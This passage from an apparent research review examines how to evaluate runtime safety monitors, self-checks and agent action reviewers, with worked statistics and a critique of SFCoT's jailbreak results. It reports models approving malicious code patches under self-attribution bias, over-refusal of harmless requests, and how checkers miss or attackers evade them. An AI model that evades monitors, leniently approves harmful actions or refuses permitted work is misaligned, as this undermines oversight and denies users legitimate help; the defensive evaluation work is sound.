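To save time, Phan and colleagues trained a small neural network that uses the model's activations on the prompt and the first few generated tokens to predict the number of checks. For each training example, they ran a check every 32 tokens until one flagged the text, and recorded how many checks it took. Harmless examples got a target of zero.

They measured safety on a type of attack that was missing from the training data, and speed on harmless summarisation. With the predictor, attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct succeeded 8% of the time, and the summaries took about 4,000 seconds. With one check on every request, the figures were 10% and 4,822 seconds. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the predictor kept the attack success rate below 3% and took 2,752 seconds on the summaries. Two checks on every request gave the same level of safety but took nearly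 4,220 seconds.

A predictor that returns zero for harmless requests is largely a prompt filter. If it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones almost as soon as the model starts writing, the system could refuse the harmful ones immediately and skip the self-checks. Testing the predictor as an ordinary prompt filter would show whether rewinding adds any benefit.

### What models can correct without help

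Early evidence on self-correction was discouraging. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to review their own answers without outside feedback. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% with one call to 91.5% with three and 89.0% with five. On common-sense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round of review.

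Earlier studies had reported gains because they used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-4's score rose to 97.5%, because the model could not change a right answer. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) attributes the difficulty to finding errors, since models could fix them once someone had pointed them out.

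Huang and colleagues also found that self-correction can appear to help because the first prompt left out instructions, a problem that applies to safety tests too. A previous study had reported that self-correction raised the score on a constrained writing task from 44.0% to 67.0%, but its critique prompt contained instructions that the first prompt lacked. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% in a single call, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

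A safety critique can have the same hidden advantage. If the first prompt doesn't mention safety and the critique asks whether the draft is harmful, the model gets a safety reminder as well as a second attempt. The section on inserted text showed that a reminder alone can have a large effect. To measure what the critique adds, a tester should include the same reminder in the first prompt.

Those results come from 2023 models, and later work is more positive for answers that are easy to check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models. On logic problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify, revision without outside feedback removed about 66% of errors on average and turned at most 2.1% of answers from right to wrong. On harder general questions, it turned up to 13.25% from right to wrong. That maximum came from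 Claude Haiku 4.5, which corrected only 12.75% of its answers, so its accuracy fell slightly.

On code-understanding tasks, *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) found that the first round of revision helped but later rounds added little. Self-critique without outside help fixed formatting and surface errors but not deeper ones.

Stav and colleagues did not test open-ended writing, which is closer to judging whether a reply is harmful. Whether a reply is harmful can't be checked the way an equation's solution can, by substituting it back in, so the results on easy-to-check tasks are probably a poor guide to safety.

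*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) sets out a useful way to weigh the two kinds of change. In simplified form:

value of revising = share repaired − λ × share spoiled − η × extra computation

Here λ is the harm of a spoiled answer relative to the benefit of a repaired one, and η is the penalty on computation. In a safety system, a repair turns a harmful output into a safe one, and a spoiled answer is a harmless reply that becomes a refusal or gets worse. Suppose one request in 1,000 leads to a harmful output, and the loop repairs 80% of those but spoils 1% of harmless replies. Per 1,000 requests, it repairs 0.8 harmful outputs and spoils about ten harmless replies. Even with no penalty on computation, the loop would be worthwhile only if a harmful output were more than about 12 times as bad as a spoiled reply.

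### Models are lenient towards their own work

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that ten models tended to rate an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own earlier output than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve a code patch that followed malicious instructions. In a coding test, the AUROC for separating working patches from broken ones was 99 in a new conversation, 92 when the model had written the patch in its previous turn, and 89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same turn.

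Explicitly telling a model that it wrote the text was not enough to cause the bias. The bias was strongest when the model had just written the text itself, so a test that uses prewritten examples can make a self-check look better than it will be in use. Giving the model more room to reason did not reliably reduce the bias.

Progressive Self-Reflection has the model judge its own reply partway through writing it, when this bias should be strong. The reported rates were measured under these conditions, so they already include any resulting mistakes. But a check by the same model in a new conversation might catch more, and would be a good baseline for any self-critique system.

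### A longer first attempt

A critique loop also gives the model more computation, which might help just as much on the first attempt. Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Think Again or Think Longer?* with Qwen3-4B on 500 mathematics problems. In the versions with checking, the same model tested its answer in at least two ways and changed it only if a test failed. Selective checking used a small classifier to choose which answers to check.

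| Method | Accuracy | Average tokens | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt, limit of 4,096 tokens | 59.0% | 4,313 | none |
| Check every answer | 75.5% | 8,125 | 2.2% |
| Check selected answers | 76.3% | 7,104 | 1.0% |
| First attempt, limit of 8,192 tokens | 76.0% | 5,124 | none |

Selective checking seems to add 17.3 percentage points over the short attempt but only 0.3 points over the longer one. The smaller gain could easily be chance, and checking uses 39% more tokens than the longer attempt. The two gains differ mainly because 45.4% of the short attempts hit their limit before finishing, so much of the apparent benefit of checking came from having room to finish.

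Checking did worse on other questions. On easier mathematics problems, checking every answer left accuracy unchanged at 93.4% but more than doubled the tokens used. On common-sense questions, it lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3%. In some failures, the model repeated its misconception in the check, so the wrong answer passed.

This study measured accuracy rather than harm, and a longer first attempt may not make a model safer. In the Qwen3 tests described earlier, turning reasoning on increased the share of harmful answers, but Phan and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o1 models in which more reasoning often lowered the attack success rate. Because a longer attempt could increase or reduce harm, a safety study has to measure its effect. The next section makes equal-budget comparison a general rule.

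### Outside checkers with known rules

An outside checker can catch errors the model misses if the task has exact rules. In *SafeInferCom*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this on robot planning problems, such as stacking blocks or loading deliveries, using a separate program to check whether each plan obeyed the rules and reached its goal.

Xu and colleagues extracted the plan at several points in each trace. Without help, the models revised fewer than 37% of unsafe plans by the next point. This figure counts any change to the earlier steps, so the share of plans the models fixed may have been even lower.

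SafeInferCom pauses when the model writes a word such as "wait" or "alternatively". It asks a temporary copy of the model to write down the plan so far, then sends this to the checker. The result determines what happens next:

- If the plan is complete and valid, the system returns it and ends the reasoning.
- If it is safe but incomplete, the model continues.
- If it breaks a rule, the system inserts a description of the failed step and the rule into the trace.
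- If the same error appears at three checks in a row, the system tells the model to rethink the whole plan.

The table shows the results for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. The last two methods that include retries allow up to three full attempts.

| Method | Valid plans | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no checker | 54.8% | 2,808 |
| Stop at the first valid plan, no feedback | 60.0% | 2,943 |
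| SafeInferCom | 78.2% | 3,220 |
| Check finished plans and retry | 83.2% | 4,014 |
| SafeInferCom with retries | 90.8% | 3,952 |

Most of SafeInferCom's gain came from the checker's feedback, since stopping at the first valid plan added only about five points. For this model, checking finished plans worked better than checking unfinished ones but used 25% more tokens, and doing both worked best. On a 32-billion-parameter model, SafeInferCom took about as long on average as a single attempt (130 seconds compared with 132), but one problem in 20 took more than 357 seconds, compared with 276 for a single attempt.

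In these tests, "unsafe" mostly refers to impossible actions, such as moving a block that has another block on top of it. The guarantee also applies only to the rules the checker has, so it wouldn't cover a hazard that nobody had written down.

### Recovering a safe action from the trace

In *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026) train a model to write a special marker followed by its new answer whenever its preferred answer changes during reasoning. An outside monitor can then read these answers without interpreting the rest of the trace.

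The safety test used Hazardworld, a grid game in which the player collects objects while avoiding certain tiles and fails after too many violations. The monitor used rules built from the outcomes of earlier moves. If the model settled on an unsafe move, the monitor replaced it with the last safe move the model had considered, or with no move.

Qwen3-8B succeeded in 46% of games both before and after learning to use the markers. With the monitor, success rose to 96%. The monitor recovered a safe move from more than 80% of the traces that ended in an unsafe one.

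The markers alone did not raise the success rate, so the monitor was essential. But the test doesn't show how much the markers added to the monitor. A simpler monitor that blocked each unsafe move and made the player wait or choose again might also have prevented most of the failures. The test was also small, with one run on each of 30 game layouts, although the rise from roughly 14 successes to 29 is too large to be explained by chance.

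The result in the same study depended heavily on exact rules. The rule-based monitor had an F1 of 99.5 at classifying moves as safe or unsafe. When Cui and colleagues trained a language model to do this from the reasoning traces with markers, its F1 ranged from 12 to 66 during training, which made it too unreliable to use even in a simple game with stated rules.

### Checking an agent's actions

Most tasks that companies give to AI agents don't have complete rules, so a checker has to use judgement. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to review each action, such as sending a file or running a command, before an agent takes it. The reviewing model can let the agent continue, ask a clarifying question or stop the action.

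The training data marked three points in each unsafe run: the first sign of danger, the step that broke the policy, and the last step at which stopping would prevent the harm. Training rewarded the monitor for letting the agent continue before the first sign of danger, preferring to ask a question while clarification could still help, and stopping the agent in time to prevent the harm.

The table shows results on 4,033 recorded runs from five benchmarks.

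| Monitor | Unsafe runs not caught in time | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| StepSafe, 4 billion parameters | 27.6% | 20.0% |
| StepSafe, 8 billion parameters | 21.7% | 25.2% |
| StepGuard | 32.7% | 21.5% |
| AgentDoG | 8.2% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 11.5% |

The smaller StepSafe model beat StepGuard, another monitor that checks each action, on both measures. AgentDoG caught more unsafe runs but also flagged most of the safe ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model with a monitoring prompt, beat the smaller StepSafe model on both measures.

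These error rates are still high for ordinary use. If one run in 1,000 were unsafe, the smaller StepSafe would interrupt about 200 safe runs for each unsafe run that occurred, and would miss more than a quarter of the unsafe ones. The monitor also judged only recorded runs, so the results show how well it can detect danger, but not whether agents would cause less harm or still finish their work after an interruption.

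### Why rule-based results don't carry over to open-ended harm

A planning checker can prove that a plan satisfies its rules. No similar test exists for whether a chemistry explanation or financial advice is harmful, because the harm depends on the details, the person asking and what they already know. The human annotators described earlier often disagreed about such cases. A developer could write a long list of rules, but deciding whether each one applied would still require judgment.

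Feedback about harm is also less useful than feedback about a plan. A planning checker can identify the exact error, such as "This block has another block on top", but a warning like "This may be harmful" doesn't specify what to change. The easiest way to satisfy that warning is to refuse, which is the wrong correction if the request was harmless. Someone who wants a working plan also has no reason to get errors past the checker, whereas someone making a harmful request will try to find wording that it accepts.

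Extra attempts can only help if the checker is exact, because a bad plan never passes. With a fallible checker, misses add up over several drafts, just as false alarms add up over repeated checks. Suppose the checker misses 10% of harmful drafts, its mistakes are independent, and every draft for a particular request is harmful. The chance that one gets through is 10% if the system refuses after the first failed draft, but 41% if it allows five drafts.

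Extra checks on the same text don't carry this risk, which may be why attack success rates against Progressive Self-Reflection mostly kept falling as Phan and colleagues allowed more checks. A builder with an imperfect checker should therefore be more willing to allow extra checks than new drafts, and should have the system refuse when the allowed drafts run out.

Exact rules can still cover part of an agent's behaviour. A company can ban an agent from sending files to outside addresses or deleting a database, and ordinary software can enforce these bans without judging the agent's reasoning. SafeInferCom and Behavior Cue Reasoning are most relevant to such limits.

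## Choosing the comparisons that show what the monitor added

Running a system with its monitor on and then off shows how much harm the whole system prevents. Measuring the monitor's own contribution requires more baselines, each of which replaces one part of the system with something simpler. The most useful baseline triggers the same intervention at random, as often as the monitor does, because this changes only which cases receive the intervention.

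| Baseline | Rival explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| The same model without a monitor, run several times | The model happened to write safer responses this time |
| A safety instruction in the prompt | Any mention of safety would have helped |
| A filter on the finished answer, at the same false alarm rate | The harm was easy to catch without reading the reasoning |
| The intervention on every request | The intervention works without a monitor |
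| The intervention at random, equally often | The system intervened often, but not on the right cases |
| Another method with the same compute | The extra computation would have helped however it was used |
| Refusal of every request | The model became less willing to answer anything |

### Repeated runs and safety instructions

A model can refuse a request on one run and comply on the next. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and a judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At a temperature of 1.0, which makes the choice of words fairly random, between 12.6% and 23.6% of prompts got more than one label across five runs. Even at a temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, 4.9% to 12.0% of prompts did. Some of those changes came from the way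 the judge labelled the responses.

Many of these changes cancel out in an average over hundreds of prompts, but not if the researcher picks prompts by their outcome. Suppose a test includes only prompts that produced a harmful output in one unmonitored run, and each has a 70% chance of doing so in any run. A second unmonitored run would show 30% fewer harmful outputs. The number of runs needed depends on the temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that one response was enough at a temperature of 0, but at 1.0 even three responses gave the right majority label only about 95% of the time.

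A safety instruction can be a strong baseline. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a reasoning model for cybersecurity that passed 54.25% of HarmBench's safety tests with no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model) and 93.00% with a suitable one. If a monitor is tested only on the model without a system prompt, testers could credit it with a reduction in harmful outputs that the prompt alone would have achieved. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), a safety instruction helped all three models tested, but its effect on harmless requests varied, so testers need to measure over-refusal for this baseline too.

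Prompt instructions don't always work. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) tested activation edits on AI agents whose overseer sometimes has to step in. On a Qwen model, edits applied through a gate removed most of the overseer's interruptions. Telling the agent in its prompt not to ask unnecessary questions increased the interruptions in all three runs, in one run from 67 to 80 per 200 tasks. This is good evidence that the edits did something the instruction couldn't.

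### Filters at the same false alarm rate

A filter on the finished answer can read everything the user would see, so it may catch more harm than a runtime monitor. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested several defences against attacks that try to make a model leak information. A system that combined all of them leaked nothing, but neither did the output filter alone. Without the filter, the other defences together let through 23 of 5,000 attacks. A test of the combined system alone would have given those defences credit for leaks that the filter could have stopped by itself. (A leak may be easier for a filter to recognise than harmful advice.)

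A fair comparison needs equal false alarm rates, and setting the same target for both systems doesn't guarantee them. *Beyond AUROC* set one detector's threshold to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless prompts. On harmless prompts from real users, the detector flagged 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the model it protected. Testers should therefore compare the false alarm rates they measure on the harmless test prompts.

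*TERM* (2026) reports such rates for several signals that track a model during generation. The signal it proposes detected 64.86% of attack prompts by the fourth step, compared with 45.52% for a signal based on the model's attention. Its measured false alarm rate was also slightly lower (4.36% vs. 5.09%), so flagging more often can't explain its higher detection rate. The signals were only used to monitor the model, so these results don't show whether acting on the signals would reduce harm or cause over-refusal.

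### A worked example of random and always-on triggers

Suppose a model without a monitor produces harmful outputs in 40% of test cases. The monitor flags 80% of those cases and 5% of the harmless ones, and the intervention prevents the harm 90% of the time. If *h* is the rate of harm without a monitor, *q* the share of harmful cases in which the system intervenes, and *e* the share of those interventions that work, then:

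remaining harm = *h* × (1 − *q* × *e*)

The monitor intervenes in 0.40 × 80% + 0.60 × 5% = 35% of all cases, so the random trigger should fire in 35% of cases too.

| System | Interventions, all cases | Interventions, harmful cases (*q*) | Remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0% | 0% | 40.0% |
| Random trigger | 35% | 35% | 27.4% |
| Monitor | 35% | 80% | 11.2% |
| Always on | 100% | 100% | 4.0% |

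The monitored system cuts harm by 28.8 percentage points, of which 12.6 come from how often it intervenes and 16.2 from choosing the right cases.

The always-on version is the safest, so the case for a monitor depends on what the intervention does to replies to harmless requests. If it spoils 20% of those it is applied to, the always-on version spoils 20% of all replies to harmless requests, the random trigger 7% and the monitor 1%. The real results for REACT had a similar pattern. Zhang and colleagues found that the gate made no difference to safety on one test set, but that refusals of harmless requests doubled without it.

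The share of the monitor's reduction that a random trigger would achieve depends on the test set. It equals the overall intervention rate divided by the detection rate, which is 35/80, or 44%, in this example. If only 1% of cases were harmful, the same monitor would intervene in 5.75% of all cases, and a random trigger would achieve about 7% of the monitor's reduction. If every case were harmful, both would intervene in 80% of cases and do equally well, so we couldn't use that test set to tell whether the monitor intervenes in the right cases.

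*SafeRI* (2026) monitors models that handle images and text. Risk in the request triggered most of its interventions on safety benchmarks, which the researchers attribute to the benchmarks using requests that are risky by design. They recommend testing whether a monitor can distinguish safe from unsafe points in responses to the same request.

### Building a fair random trigger

A random trigger also has to fire at similar points in the trace as the monitor does, because early interventions tend to work better. One way to do this is to record when the monitor intervened on each request, then shuffle those records among the requests.

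Random controls are easy to get wrong. *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (2026), a study of rules, or gates, for selecting trading strategies, discarded its first two random controls. One always let the best-looking strategy through, so it behaved as if there were no gate. The other always adopted some strategy, so the researchers couldn't match its adoption rate to the gate's. The final control adopts the best-looking strategy with a fixed probability and otherwise adopts nothing.

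Comparing a monitor with a simple rule that fires equally often is a harder test than comparing it with a random trigger. *Target-State Risk-Aligned Conditional Execution for Embodied Tracking* (2026) describes a learned gate that slows a machine that is following a moving target. The gate acted on 1.6% of steps and lowered the collision rate by 3.28 points. A rule that slowed the machine when the target was close, tuned to act about as often, lowered the rate by 0.68 points, and the interval for that reduction included zero. Slowing the machine all the time also reduced collisions but made it worse at following its target.

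The equivalent comparison for a monitor that reads reasoning is a trigger that reads only the prompt. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained probes on the activations at the first token of the trace, before any visible reasoning. The probes predicted refusals in four open reasoning models with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. A monitor could therefore easily beat a random trigger without using the reasoning.

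The tester can also keep the monitor and change the intervention. *Human Interventions as Labels* tested control edits behind the same gate. On a Qwen model, the control edits had no effect. On a Gemma model, the intended edit reduced interruptions by 63%, but an edit meant to change the writing style reduced them by 89%, so the intended direction wasn't what mattered most on that model.

### Spending the same compute another way

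To match compute, a tester counts every token the monitored system generates, including critiques, discarded drafts and guard model outputs, and gives a simpler method the same number of tokens. If the guard model processes many more input tokens than it generates, the tester should count those input tokens too.

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tested seven methods for improving a model's answers, including self-criticism and debate between copies of the model. It compared each method with a baseline of asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer, using as many tokens as the method under test. In 36 comparisons on mathematics, with models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the method was never reliably better than the baseline, and in ten it was reliably worse.

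In one of these tests, debate raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 83.3% for a single attempt to 86.7%. Repeated sampling with the same amount of compute reached 89.0%. The gap between debate and sampling was within the margin of error, but the test gave no sign that debate helped more than extra attempts.

Some methods pass this test. In *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), using a supervisor model to criticise individual reasoning steps beat repeated sampling at matched compute by 5.0 and 8.3 points on two benchmarks.

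Taking the most common answer is a poor baseline for safety. If a model complies with a harmful request 60% of the time, a majority vote over five responses results in compliance about 68% of the time. A better baseline is to generate several responses, return the one that a guard model scores as safest, and have a different judge grade it. Ghosal and colleagues made a similar comparison when they tested whether extra samples could replace SafeThink's inserted phrase.

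Testers should also report how often the system acted. Reflexion has a model retry when it thinks its answer is wrong. Mirzaei found that the smallest model never retried, because it judged all its answers correct. A safety monitor could similarly judge every output safe, and its low false alarm rate would look like a strength.

### Refusing everything

A system that refuses every request has an attack success rate of 0% and an over-refusal rate of 100%. Any test that uses only harmful prompts would rank it first. Ordinary harmless prompts are enough to expose this, but smaller increases in refusal show up mainly on borderline prompts, such as a question about how to kill a frozen process. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) lists five sets of prompts for studying this problem: XSTest, OKTest, PHTest, OR-Bench and FalseReject.

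Models that refuse more harmful prompts also tend to refuse more borderline ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.836 between the two. Qwen 3.5 models had safety scores of 98% to 99% but answered only 78% to 84% of harmless prompts.

A more demanding baseline refuses a random share of requests. If the original model has an attack success rate *A* and an over-refusal rate *O*, refusing a random share *r* of all requests gives:

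attack success rate = *A* × (1 − *r*)

over-refusal rate = *O* + (1 − *O*) × *r*

From this we can calculate how much over-refusal would accompany a given fall in successful attacks if a defence could not tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Ri and colleagues tested three runtime defences on 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts. The table applies the formula to their results for SafeRemind, which inserts reminders when the model is fairly certain of its next token.

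| Model | Attack success, before → after | Over-refusal, before → after | Over-refusal from random refusals with the same attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% → 80.8% | 6.0% → 11.0% | 12.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% → 32.5% | 21.2% → 44.9% | 63.7% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% → 33.3% | 38.5% → 70.4% | 56.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% → 21.3% | 44.9% → 49.2% | 55.7% |

SafeRemind was clearly better than random refusals on Olmo, only slightly better on Qwen, and worse on Phi. The other two defences, SAFEPATH and Progressive Self-Reflection, also did worse than random refusals on Phi. Progressive Self-Reflection did not change the attack success rate on Qwen3-8B, although it had a large effect on ordinary chat models in earlier tests.

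Ri and colleagues deliberately chose difficult harmful prompts. The harmless ones were probably difficult too, since GPT-OSS-20B refused 44.9% of them without any defence. These methods would probably interfere with far fewer everyday requests.

### A learned stopping rule against a fixed budget

*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) makes an unusually careful comparison between a monitor and a simple baseline that cuts off every trace after the same number of tokens. The monitor, LearnStop, determines when a model has reasoned enough. It pauses the trace at up to 14 points and prompts the model for a provisional answer. A small classifier then estimates whether it is safe to stop, using eight features such as the model's confidence and whether its answer has changed.

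Dong and colleagues counted a question as lost if the model would have answered it correctly with full reasoning but got it wrong after stopping early. They used calibration questions to find settings for which they could be 95% confident that at most 5% of all questions would be lost. For each method, they then used whichever of these settings required the least compute. They tested 15 combinations of model and benchmark, each with 50 random splits into calibration and test questions. They trained the classifier on a separate set of questions.

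LearnStop saved 22.7% of tokens on average compared with full reasoning. That looks like a clear success until one sees that the fixed budget saved 20.5%. The averages also hide large differences between tasks, as these results for Qwen3-32B show:

| Benchmark | Saved by fixed budget | Saved by LearnStop | LearnStop's lead, same limit | LearnStop's lead, same realised risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
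| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 33.6% | 50.6% | +17.0 points | +17.0 points |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 18.3% | 28.7% | +10.4 points | +8.2 points |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 4.7% | 19.2% | +14.6 points | +3.7 points |
| MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) | 33.4% | 19.2% | −14.3 points | −13.2 points |

The last column shows LearnStop's estimated lead if both methods had lost the same share of questions in practice. On GPQA-Diamond, LearnStop lost 1.8% of questions and the fixed budget lost 1.0%, although both had met the same 5% limit. Most of LearnStop's apparent lead there came from losing more questions. For a safety monitor, the equivalent is to compare the remaining harm at the same measured over-refusal rate.

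Learning helped most on the two mathematics benchmarks with Qwen3 models, where LearnStop led by 10.4 to 17.0 points under the same limit. LearnStop combined several signals to decide which traces could end early. On MMLU-Pro, the fixed budget did better on average for all four models, by 4.4 to 14.3 points. A fixed budget cuts every long trace, and this lost no correct answers on the 18% to 41% of questions that the models got wrong even with full reasoning. Stopping rules that used a single signal, such as confidence, did worse than the fixed budget in 13 of the 15 combinations, even when the researchers could choose among four such rules.

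Which method did better also depended on the limit, changing at least once in eight of the 15 combinations as the permitted share of lost questions rose from 5% to 20%. Similarly, a monitor could outperform its baseline at one false alarm rate and underperform it at another.

Dong and colleagues also kept the baseline strong by letting the fixed budget use many possible lengths. Restricting it to LearnStop's 14 stopping points would have increased LearnStop's lead on the Qwen3 mathematics tests by 1.4 to 3.3 points. A safety study can weaken its baseline by optimising the phrase the monitor inserts but not the safety instruction it is compared with.

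This study measured saved tokens and lost answers, so it isn't evidence that monitors reduce harm. It does show how a system can look useful compared with no intervention but add little over a simple alternative, or do worse than it.

### Reporting the reduction

A paper should give both the relative reduction in harm, which shows how well the system works on harmful cases, and the absolute reduction, which shows how much harm it prevents per request. In the worked example, the rate of harm falls by 72%, or 28.8 percentage points. If the original rate were 2%, the same monitor would still cut it by 72%, but that would be only 1.44 points.

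A test can't show that an intervention reduces a behavior if the behavior never occurs without the intervention. *PRISM* (2026) studies activation edits in models that use tools. In one of its validation tests, two unedited models took none of the relevant actions in 340 responses each, so no edit could lower the count. This doesn't show that the models were safe, because zero in 340 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9%.

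Tests should use the same prompts with and without the monitor and compare the results prompt by prompt. Let *b* be the number of prompts that are harmful only without the monitor, *c* the number that are harmful only with it, and *n* the total. Then:

reduction = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

Suppose that, out of 200 prompts, the monitor turns 55 harmful outputs safe and five safe outputs harmful. The rate of harmful outputs falls by 25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors) of about 18 to 32 points. Treating the two runs as if they used different prompts would widen the interval to about 17 to 33. The paired counts also show that five outputs became harmful, which can't be seen from the two overall percentages.

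If each prompt has several responses, the researcher should average them first or resample whole prompts when calculating the interval, because responses to the same prompt are not independent. Resampling prompts accounts for the choice of prompts but not for variation between runs, a limit Mirzaei notes in his own intervals. Dong and colleagues repeated one MMLU-Pro comparison with new traces and got differences from −5.2 to +3.4 points, so a single set of traces could have favored either method.

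The most important confidence interval is for the monitor's lead over the best simple baseline. In the worked example, the differences that need intervals are the 16.2-point lead over the random trigger and the savings in harmless replies over the always-on version. A statistically significant result for the whole 28.8-point reduction does not show whether either difference is significant.

Differences due to chance can look large in small samples. In *PresenceBench* (2026), a method for adapting replies to a user's state produced six safety failures in 72 cases, compared with one in 72 without it. The difference was 6.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 15.7. *PresenceBench* reports this as a reason for further study rather than as an effect, which is the right way to handle such a result even when it favours a new method.

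A statistically insignificant difference doesn't mean that two systems are equally safe. With 150 paired questions, Mirzaei could reliably detect only differences of about five or six points or more. Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many prompts.

Researchers who make many comparisons also need to correct for the number of tests. The Holm correction multiplies the smallest *p*-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less than that number, and so on. Mirzaei's ten significant results remained significant when the correction was applied within each combination of model and benchmark, but only two did when it was applied across all 36 comparisons.

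These calculations don't help if the researcher tuned the system on the test prompts. A monitor needs one set of data for training and choosing the intervention, another for setting the threshold, and a third for the final test. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) builds its activation edits from one group of prompts, tests safety on 160 others, and repeats its main comparisons with six different splits. It also compares edits of equal size, so that no method scores better just because it makes a larger change. Researchers should tune the baselines with the same data and effort as the monitor.

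Even a well-designed test on a fixed set of prompts can overstate how much protection a monitor will give, because real attackers can change their approach when an attempt fails.

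## Checking one reported reduction step by step

Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *SFCoT* that their monitor cut the success rate of jailbreaks against Qwen3-8B from 58.97% to 12.31%. The drop is too large to be chance. But they did not test a safety prompt, and in another study a two-sentence prompt produced almost the same drop in the same model, on different jailbreaks, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required monitoring the reasoning.

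### How SFCoT scores a step

SFCoT, short for Safer Chain-of-Thought, splits the trace into steps and gives each one three scores between 0 and 1. As in SafeThink, a higher score means safer.

- The lexical score comes from a list of sensitive words and text patterns.
- The semantic score comes from a small neural network that judges what the step means, including evasive phrasing.
- The policy score considers the step in the context of the whole trace, looking for attempts to get around rules and for inconsistent logic.

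The system combines them with fixed weights:

safety score = 0.3 × lexical + 0.5 × semantic + 0.2 × policy

These weights give the least influence to the score designed to catch sophisticated attacks. In an example with invented scores, the programmer who wants to kill a frozen process gets a lexical score of 0.2 because of the word "kill", and 0.9 on the other two scores, for a total of 0.69. A harmful step with innocent wording gets 1.0 for words and 0.9 for meaning, but the policy scorer correctly gives it 0. Its total is 0.75, so SFCoT would treat it as safer than the programmer's step.

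The total determines what happens next:

| Safety score | What SFCoT does |
|---|---|
| High | Lets the model continue |
| In between (the grey zone) | Writes several paraphrases of the step and scores each one |
| Below the threshold | Stops the reasoning and ends generation |

The paraphrase check assumes that a safe statement stays safe however someone words it. If *S₁* to *S_K* are the scores of the *K* paraphrases and *m* is their average, the system calculates:

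variance = [(*S₁* − *m*)² + … + (*S_K* − *m*)²] / *K*

If the variance is above a limit, SFCoT rewrites the step and continues. If several attempts fail, it returns a warning or another standard reply.

Disagreement between paraphrases is an odd trigger on its own. If five paraphrases all score 0.45, the variance is zero, so a step that looks doubtful in every wording would pass. Four scores of 0.9 and one of 0.5 have a variance of 0.026, which might be enough to trigger a rewrite of a step that mostly looks safe. Pan and colleagues also give a formula for the average, but they describe only the variance as a reason to intervene. They don't give the thresholds, the number of paraphrases or the variance limit, so other researchers can't reproduce the system exactly.

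### The counts behind the percentages

The test used 195 prompts from JailBreakV-28K, and every reported attack success rate matches a whole number of them:

| Version | Harmful outputs | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 115 | 58.97% | 52% to 66% |
| Filter on the finished answer | 88 | 45.13% | 38% to 52% |
| SFCoT without the paraphrase check | 36 | 18.46% | 14% to 24% |
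| SFCoT without rewriting | 27 | 13.85% | 10% to 19% |
| SFCoT | 24 | 12.31% | 8% to 18% |

The intervals, which are not in the paper, use the Wilson method. For a rate *p* measured on *n* prompts, with *z* = 1.96, the limits are:

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends this method or a Bayesian one for small tests. In its simulations with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

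The paper calculates its improvement figures in two different ways. SFCoT's 79.1% improvement over the unmonitored model is the drop divided by the starting rate, the normal way to calculate a relative decrease. The "49.9% relative decrease" reported from adding the paraphrase check is instead the drop divided by the final rate. Dividing by the starting rate of 18.46% gives 33%. The same correction changes the benefit of rewriting from 12.5% to 11%.

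Another figure may be mislabelled. Pan and colleagues report that 23.08% of reasoning steps entered the paraphrase check, but this may be the share of the 195 prompts that had at least one grey-zone step. 45 out of 195 is 23.08%, and a percentage with two decimals has only about a 2% chance of matching a whole number of 195 prompts by accident.

### How much could be chance

Going from 115 harmful outputs to 24 is a reduction of 46.7 percentage points. The paper doesn't show how the output for each prompt changed, but the paired formula from the previous section can still give a cautious estimate. In the worst case, all 24 remaining harmful outputs came from prompts that had produced safe outputs without the monitor. Even then, the 95% interval for the reduction would be about 37 to 57 points.

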